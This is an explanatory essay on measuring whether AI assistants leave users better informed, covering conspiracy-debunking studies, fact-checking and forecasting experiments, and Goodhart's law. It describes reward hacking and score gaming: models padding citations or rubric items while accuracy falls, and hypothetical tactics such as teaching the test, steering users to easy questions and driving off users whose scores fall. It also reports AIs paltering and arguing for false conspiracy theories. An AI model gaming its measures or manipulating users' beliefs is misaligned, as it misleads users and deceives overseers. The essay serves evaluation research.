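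Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20% among people who discussed their theory with an AI chatbot, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Science*, which published the study, later issued a warning about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the fall in belief was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

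Other studies have found similar effects on more sensitive subjects. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI that fact-checked each person's own claim reduced confidence in it, compared with an unrelated conversation and with a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports the same effect on beliefs that are old and persistent.

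Facts seem to be the main reason that talking to an AI can reduce false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people that changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments weakened the effect substantially. This is encouraging because it suggests that people changed their beliefs in response to good evidence, not merely because the AI was friendly.

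These studies can't measure discernment, however, because nearly every theory was false and the goal was always to reduce belief. The 2024 conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't covered. People may have learned to weigh evidence better, or they may have become warier of any claim about a secret plot, including true ones.

### An AI that argues for the false side

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Their belief in the theory started at an average of 55 out of 100.

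| Measure | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0 to 100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Gave information they had not heard before (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Change in trust in generative AI (1 to 7) | +0.52 | +0.37 |

For a person with the average starting belief in a false theory, the Brier score would rise from 0.30 to 0.47 after a conversation with the AI that argued for the theory and fall to 0.18 after one with the AI that argued against it. Participants still rated the first AI as more informative, more convincing and more pleasant. A company choosing between the two by user ratings would have chosen the one that misled users. Participants' ratings followed the same pattern in a second experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, which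 argued for the theories just as readily.

Part of the gap in ratings is probably due to the choice of subject. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the AI that argued against those theories had to contradict them. They rated the two AIs about equally for bias. Arguing for the truth also had one advantage that the averages hide. When the AI argued against their theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

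In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by about 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for one. Most of what the AI said in support of the theories was now true, but it misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice called paltering. A developer who checked each sentence would therefore have found little wrong, and the researchers found the problem only by asking users what they believed.

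In the fourth experiment, which tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to argue for the theory and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Conversations against the theory cut the share of people who would post in its favor by about 24 percentage points, while conversations in its favor had much less effect on posting. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they report believing, so a belief rating may not predict what they pass on to others.

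One-sided advice can also do harm when no conspiracy theory is involved. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims and stated their confidence. After they consulted a single AI adviser, their average Brier score went from 0.266 to 0.335, a worse score than answering 50% every time would have given. When people instead watched two AIs debate the claim, the average score improved from 0.272 to 0.231.

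### Fact-checks of headlines

An assistant intended to help can still reduce users' accuracy. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed more than 2,000 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, one could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts, and one saw fact-checks by humans.

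ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. It labeled 20% of the true headlines false and gave an unsure verdict on the rest. On average, its verdicts did not improve people's discernment, while the human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false ones more when its verdict was unsure. In *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT is now outdated and that participants saw only a single response from it. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the experiment still shows how a high score on false claims can hide damage to people's belief in true ones.

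*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) tested whether people get better at spotting fake news by discussing it with an AI. Sixty-seven people judged real and fabricated news items in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed the same items with GPT-4o, and then judged new ones without help. The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

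The study had no group that never used the AI, so boredom or harder items might explain some of the decline. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they had any help, fell by a smaller amount, which could be due to chance. This suggests that some of the later drop came from fatigue or short-term reliance. Participants' own impressions would not have revealed the decline. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that about a quarter of them felt they were getting better at detecting fakes even as their performance declined.

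### Help with forecasting

Questions about the future have the unusual advantage that neither the researchers nor the AI can know the answers when people make their predictions, and everyone can check the predictions later.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo prompted to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. A second group could consult the same model prompted to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts. Average error, adjusted for the spread of answers to each question, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecaster prompt and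 0.64 with the overconfident prompt.

The overconfident assistant helped as much as the careful one, which is odd because its own forecasts were much worse. Its forecast of the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea was 471% too high, while the careful assistant's was off by 20%. A single question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the careful assistant reduced participants' error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the study did not isolate why people improved. Many participants may have had no idea of the right order of magnitude, so even a poor assistant gave them a starting point.

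AI advice is now much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. People may still fail to benefit from them. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared the forecasts of people working with an AI to prices on the betting site Polymarket. Most people either copied the model or used it to confirm a guess they had already made, and those who used it for confirmation did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model and matched or beat the market. An average over all participants would hide these differences.

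In an experiment reported in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers forecast the price of Nvidia's shares. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. But all the managers were predicting the same share price, so the experiment had only one outcome, and if the price had jumped, the more optimistic managers would have seemed better at forecasting.

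The effect is harder to detect outside the laboratory. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that the typical errors of AI models had spread to human forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, and found none. The study could not assign people to use AI or not. Forecasters on Metaculus are also experienced and care about calibration, so ordinary users may well be easier to influence.

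A well-calibrated assistant does not necessarily make its users well calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people judged whether cells were blasts (immature blood cells), before and after a phase in which they saw an AI's output. One group saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI, another saw the same probabilities after the researchers had corrected them, and a third saw only yes-or-no verdicts. The overly cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. People are often overconfident, so an AI that errs in the opposite direction may bring their confidence closer to the right level. A developer who tested only the AI's calibration would have rejected the overly cautious version, even though it improved users' calibration.

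### Who decides what is true

All of these scores need an answer key, which is easy to write for trivia and tax calculations. But Conlon and Schwardmann could measure errors on only seven of their 30 problems, because the others depended on people's preferences. To judge the conspiracy theories in their 2026 experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used an AI model with web access, which rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. Rating chemtrails false seems fair, but, as with AI models that rate search results, the AI that marks the answers may share mistakes with the one that talks to users.

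The truth may also be unknown when researchers ask. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations immediately after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about both events, even though there was no large body of evidence against the theories yet. These beliefs could not be scored against a settled answer, but the result could be defended on the grounds that a specific accusation with little evidence at the time deserved low confidence. If an investigation later confirmed part of such a theory, a person who had been talked out of it would then have a worse Brier score than one who had not.

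Contested questions have no answer key. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded people's positions on factual claims and on matters of opinion before and after they read an AI's response. In 21% of cases, people switched to the AI's side when it disagreed with them, and in about 29% they held their own view more strongly after it agreed. A researcher can work out how many of the changes on factual claims were improvements, but from the changes on matters of opinion she can learn only that the AI had influence. She could still ask people about facts that bear on the dispute. If the question is whether a country should adopt a four-day working week, for example, she could ask what happened to output in the firms that tried it.

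Measured accuracy and calibration depend on the claims tested as well as on users' answers. Brier scores (lower is better) from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some sets are harder than others, so a score of 0.19 on one set may reflect more skill than 0.12 on another. The mix of true and false claims also affects the result. Suppose a fact-checking assistant lowers people's belief in false headlines by 20 points and in true ones by 5. In a test with equal numbers of each, people's beliefs end up 7.5 points closer to the truth on average. In a news feed where 95 of every 100 headlines are true, the same assistant leaves them 3.75 points further away. Experiments usually test equal numbers of true and false headlines, a mix that most people don't see in their news.

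### First ratings, fading and cost

Answering the first round of questions can change people's answers in the second, because explaining a belief can expose gaps in it and repetition can make a claim seem truer. A control group that answers the same questions removes most of this problem. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had some people rate their conspiracy theory before describing their evidence for it, and the conversations worked about as well. But people who have just rated a claim may pay more attention when the assistant mentions it, and a control group cannot correct for that. Researchers can avoid this by skipping the first rating, as Schoenegger and colleagues did in their main forecasting task, and relying on random assignment to make the groups alike. They then need more participants, because they can't subtract each person's starting point.

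A second rating five minutes after a conversation may also measure a change that does not last. Long follow-ups, such as the two-month one in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, are rare, and people who return for a follow-up may differ from those who do not. Rani and colleagues lost 28 of their 105 participants over four weeks and excluded another ten for failing attention checks.

All this makes the method slow and expensive compared with counting thumbs-up ratings. Of the 3,988 people who entered the first *Just the Facts* experiment, 1,290 remained in the analysis, mostly because many people named no conspiracy theory they believed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two assistants, a company needs about 400 people per assistant. For a difference of 0.05, it needs about 6,300 per assistant. At the $5 that Schoenegger and colleagues paid each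 forecaster, the larger test would cost about $63,000 in participant fees. A large developer could afford that before a major release, but not for each of the thousands of small changes it tests in a year.

### Persuasion that points at the truth

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that people reasoned better. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the AI moved people about equally far toward accurate beliefs or away from them, depending on its instructions. An assistant that could persuade its users of anything would score very well on a test in which it was always right, but those users would also believe it when it was wrong.

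Studies can test whether users recognize an assistant's mistakes by including questions it gets wrong and checking whether users follow it less often on those. Many studies leave such questions out. Before their experiment, Rani and colleagues ran their AI on 55 news items and dropped the six it misjudged, so participants never discussed an item on which it was likely to mislead them. Participants changed a wrong first answer in 81% of conversations and kept a right one in 99%. Together with the 21-point gain in accuracy, these figures imply that people started out right about 73% of the time. If the six items had stayed in and people had followed the AI's wrong verdicts as readily as its right ones, the gain would have been about 13 points instead of 21.

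## Whether a measure of epistemic benefit can survive being optimized

The assistants in the previous section's experiments had not trained on the belief tests that researchers gave their users, so a better score was fair evidence that people were better informed. A company that made such a score its goal would select and train its assistant for whatever raises it. Pessimists expect belief scores to fail under that pressure, as thumbs-up ratings did, because a person's answers about ten claims on one afternoon are also only a proxy for how well informed she is. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds more generally that the more people rely on a statistic to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

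### Four ways a measure can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a goal and its measure. They call the simplest one regressional and write that it "cannot be avoided". Every imperfect measure contains some random error, and the highest score tends to include error in its favor. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of an assistant whose true effects on users' accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its test has random error with the same standard deviation. The winner will score about 2.6 points above average, but only about 1.3 of those points will be real, so the company still gains, but less than it thinks.

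In the extremal form, a relationship that holds among ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that looked up answers and was rewarded for searching, for citations that looked well grounded, and for using the right format. At first its reward and its accuracy rose together. Later the reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the length limit did not help, which suggested that the reward was the cause. Answers with citations may be better on average, but not once a model has learned to add citations for the reward.

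The causal form arises when a developer changes something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. People who open an assistant's sources are probably better informed than people who don't, because curious people tend both to open sources and to be well informed. If the developer makes the sources open automatically, the number of sources opened rises, but nobody learns more.

In the adversarial form, someone with different aims exploits the measure, like the website owners who invent a doctor's credentials to please Google's raters. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A product team whose bonus depended on users' accuracy scores would have a similar incentive to exploit the measure.

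### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as optimization pressure increases. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. A language model then drafted *n* answers to each question, and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. True quality, compared with that of the starting model, followed this formula:

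R = d(α − βd)

Here *d* is the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true quality peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10, although the small reward model's scores keep rising. Doubling β halves both the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

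These values are only an illustration. The largest experiment of this kind used 60,000 drafts per question, which gives a *d* of about 3.2. Reaching a *d* of 5 would take about 200 billion drafts. Gao and colleagues still saw quality rise and then fall, so β must sometimes have been larger relative to α than in the example. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping earlier.

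Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real judges may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, an error their setup leaves out. When users cannot check answers, this error adds to the gap the formula describes.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train an assistant directly on preference data. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

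### When the damage is mild or severe

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise and then fall as a measure is optimized, but can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. Errors in the measure matter when they favor particular kinds of answer. If a measure overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and optimizing it does no harm.

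The size of the largest errors matters too. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the case in which both true quality and the measure's errors follow bell curves. If the two are independent, the real share of a high score is:

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of errors)

If true quality and measurement error follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, 80% of the gain in the score is real, however hard the developer optimizes. The measure becomes less useful for telling the top candidates apart, but their quality keeps improving. In some measures, very large errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts, and the highest scores then come mostly from error. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, true quality falls toward zero as the score rises. Time spent is probably more vulnerable to this problem than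 a belief score, because a few people may talk to an assistant all day, while a Brier score can't be worse than 1.

A measure with bounded scores can still fail badly when a model is optimized against it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on an imperfect measure of legal reasoning, whose accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed the other way. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 50% to 33% while the score rose. The model was then still at a distance of less than 0.1 from the starting model, so keeping it close to the starting model would not have protected against the decline.

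Detailed grading criteria do not prevent this either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with each answer scored against a checklist. Its true score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while its checklist score rose to 72%.

More capable systems may need less optimization pressure to exploit a measure's flaws. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result called Goldilocks' law. Optimizing a flawed measure can still improve results if the system's capabilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe. The proof concerns an abstract agent that can bring about a vast range of outcomes, so it does not show how close any real assistant is to that point. Gao and colleagues found that a model five times larger did not overoptimize more,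 though they compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

### How to raise belief scores without informing people

Suppose a company pays a team according to a score for how much its assistant improves users' beliefs. Even an honest team can go wrong by keeping whichever changes raise the score. The attacks below are inferred from how such scores work, not taken from records of what any company has done.

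The assistant could steer people toward easy questions. Suppose users have an average Brier score of 0.04 on easy questions and 0.24 on hard ones, where lower is better. Raising the share of easy questions from a half to four-fifths improves the overall average from 0.14 to 0.08, even though no one's answers get better. Comparing users with a control group that answers the same questions would expose this. The team might then favor questions that people get wrong at first but can answer correctly after learning a single fact, and avoid any that take an hour of thought.

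The assistant could also teach users the answers to the test. If the team knows the test includes a claim about how long the flu lasts, the assistant can find reasons to mention the flu. Users learn that fact, but their score is no longer evidence about the thousands of claims the test leaves out. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a model for programs that passed two simple tests. Passing those tests correlated with people's verdicts on a program (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But the trained model wrote more wrong programs that people accepted, so close agreement with human judgment did not make the measure safe to optimize.

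If the company measures only calibration, the assistant can improve the score by moving everyone's confidence toward the base rate, the share of claims that are true. As the previous section's example showed, users can then be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. The Brier score is harder to game because it gets worse when a well-informed user moves to the base rate. But it can still improve when a poorly informed user does. Someone who was 90% sure of everything would become less overconfident, which has some value, but her discernment would still be zero.

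An assistant can also do well on this measure by persuading people without explaining anything, since users who take its word score as well as those who understand its reasons, as long as it is right about the tested claims. Asking users how confident they are would not expose the problem, because Wen and colleagues found that people were more confident in their mistaken approval of wrong answers after the models had been trained.

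Finally, the assistant could raise the average gain by driving away users whose scores fall. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users improve by 6 points and 300 get worse by 4, for an average gain of 3. If 200 of the second group leave because the assistant irritates them, the average gain among the remaining 800 is 4.75. Researchers can prevent this by counting everyone they assigned to the assistant, but then they have to find the people who left and persuade them to take the test.

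### Questions that the developer cannot prepare for

Optimists reply that good design can block many of these attacks. An outside body could write new questions for every test and keep them secret until afterward, which makes teaching the test much harder. The case for this rests mainly on argument, but experiments with reward models offer some indirect support. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of dividing training into *k* rounds and training a new reward model on fresh feedback for each. For reinforcement learning, where quality follows a slightly different formula, this adds:

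βd × ln(k)

With β at 0.1 and *d* at 5, two rounds add 0.35 to true quality, four add 0.69 and eight add 1.04, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.35. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that fresh feedback slows overoptimization with diminishing returns. *Rubric Dropout* proposes a related remedy, which is to withhold part of the checklist during training.

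A developer can still learn what kinds of questions to expect. It can also learn a little from each published score about which changes raise scores on the hidden questions, so by submitting hundreds of versions it can gradually fit its assistant to them. New questions cost money to write and check. And because scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, the developer has to retest the old version each time the questions change.

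Questions about the future give more protection, since nobody can leak an answer that does not exist yet. A team can still raise its score by encouraging questions about events that are nearly certain. A popular assistant's forecasts might also change the events they predict. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then alter the wind. Similarly, an assistant that told millions of people that a bank was likely to fail could start a run that made it fail. Forecasts also take time to check, and skill at predicting exchange rates is weak evidence about an assistant's effect on beliefs about history or medicine.

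### Ratings after the consequences are known

There is better evidence for asking users to rate an answer after they learn its outcome. Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could return the product.

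| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real gain to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were almost the same for a chatbot that helped customers and one that harmed them. The ratings correlated significantly with real gain for the harmful chatbot but not for the helpful one, which suggests that training on the ratings had made them a worse measure.

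The remaining weakness is that people don't always find out whether advice was good. Shoppers who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have been penalized. An assistant could learn to prefer advice whose failures stay hidden, and some beliefs are never tested. Simulating outcomes avoids waiting for real ones, but the model running the simulation may share the assistant's mistakes. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

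### Approval from people who usually disagree

Flattery is hard to give to two opponents at once. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, makes use of this. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful each note is. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as:

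μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is the rater's general generosity. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's slant, f_n, are positions on a single scale that mostly reflects political orientation. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support. X normally publishes a note only if its remaining quality, i_n, exceeds 0.40.

An AI company could likewise require that answers about gun control win approval from both supporters and opponents. An answer that took the user's side would then lose points with the other group. But both groups may approve of a false answer because they share a mistake, and one of them may resent a true answer. A company that trained on this measure might get bland answers that offend nobody.

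People can also fake agreement. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), four of whose seven authors work on Community Notes, simulated this on X's historical data in *Gaming Consensus*. With fewer than ten additional ratings per note, a coordinated group could have pushed up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold. They estimate that this would cost about $30 per note without X's other safeguards. X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X requested ratings from 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

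Suppressing good notes may be easier than promoting bad ones. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published algorithm on artificial ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The simulations left out the attention a published note attracts on the real site, which can change its rating.

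Even with honest raters, the system was slow and selective. When every simulated rater judged every note, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40% in every condition Truong and colleagues tried. X published 8.3% of notes between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Requiring broad agreement therefore works better for checking a sample of answers than for judging every answer as it appears.

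### Auditors and vetoes

Outside auditors could run the belief tests, choosing the questions and the participants. This would address most of the attacks above, because the team that benefits from a high score would no longer control the measurement. The case for auditors again rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, but Community Notes shows the value of access. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders could find the weaknesses and help fix them, although attackers can read the same files. Truong and colleagues could not study the similar systems at Meta and TikTok, because neither company gives outsiders its data or algorithms.

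A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, or submit a version that differs from the one it releases. Auditors who judge answers by reading them can also be misled by persuasive answers, as the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment were.

A company can also use the measure as a veto. It would still choose between versions by ratings, retention and whatever else it values, but refuse to release any version that leaves users less accurate than the current one. X's check on requested ratings works this way, since it can block a note but never publish one. So does the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, which stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs but does not reward anything. OpenAI has likewise promised to block sycophantic releases even if their A/B tests are good.

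The veto puts much less optimization pressure on the measure, because a version gains nothing by scoring far above the bar. But some harmful versions will pass by luck. If a company tests 20 harmful changes in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the company repeats the test with new participants whenever a version passes, that chance falls to about 5%. However, some good versions will fail, and a veto gives developers no reason to improve users' beliefs beyond the current level.

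### How much pressure a measure can bear

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much difference a veto makes. With a poor measure, where α is 1 and β is 0.5, if an assistant drafts 1,000 answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, *d* is about 2.4 and true quality falls by 0.5. If it instead discards the lower-scoring half of its drafts and shows one of the rest at random, *d* is about 0.8 and true quality rises by 0.5. Gao and colleagues did not test filters, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a measure too weak to serve as a target can still help remove the worst answers.

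More data raises the limit slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the earlier kind of experiment with newer models, training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% over that range. Measured by KL divergence, 500 times as much data supports about twice as much optimization, and optimizing further risks making answers worse. A large reward model again stood in for human judgment, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real people for future work.

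*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) argues that some distortion is inherent in metrics, so a company needs to be able to detect when its measure has stopped working. Developers could see the failures of the search model and the medical model only because they also tracked accuracy on questions outside the reward. For beliefs, the equivalent would be a slower and more expensive test, such as a follow-up a month later with different questions and everyone from the original sample. The company can keep optimizing while both its usual measure and this test improve, but if only the usual measure improves, it should stop and return to an earlier version.

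A belief test is therefore most likely to stay valid if the people who benefit from a high score don't choose the questions or the participants, if its errors are small and unrelated to anything the developer can change, and if the company uses it for only a few decisions a year. It would not stay valid if used directly for training. An assistant trains on far more answers than any company could test on people, so the developer would need a reward model that predicts how each answer will change a user's beliefs. That model would be another proxy, and the assistant would learn to exploit its mistakes.
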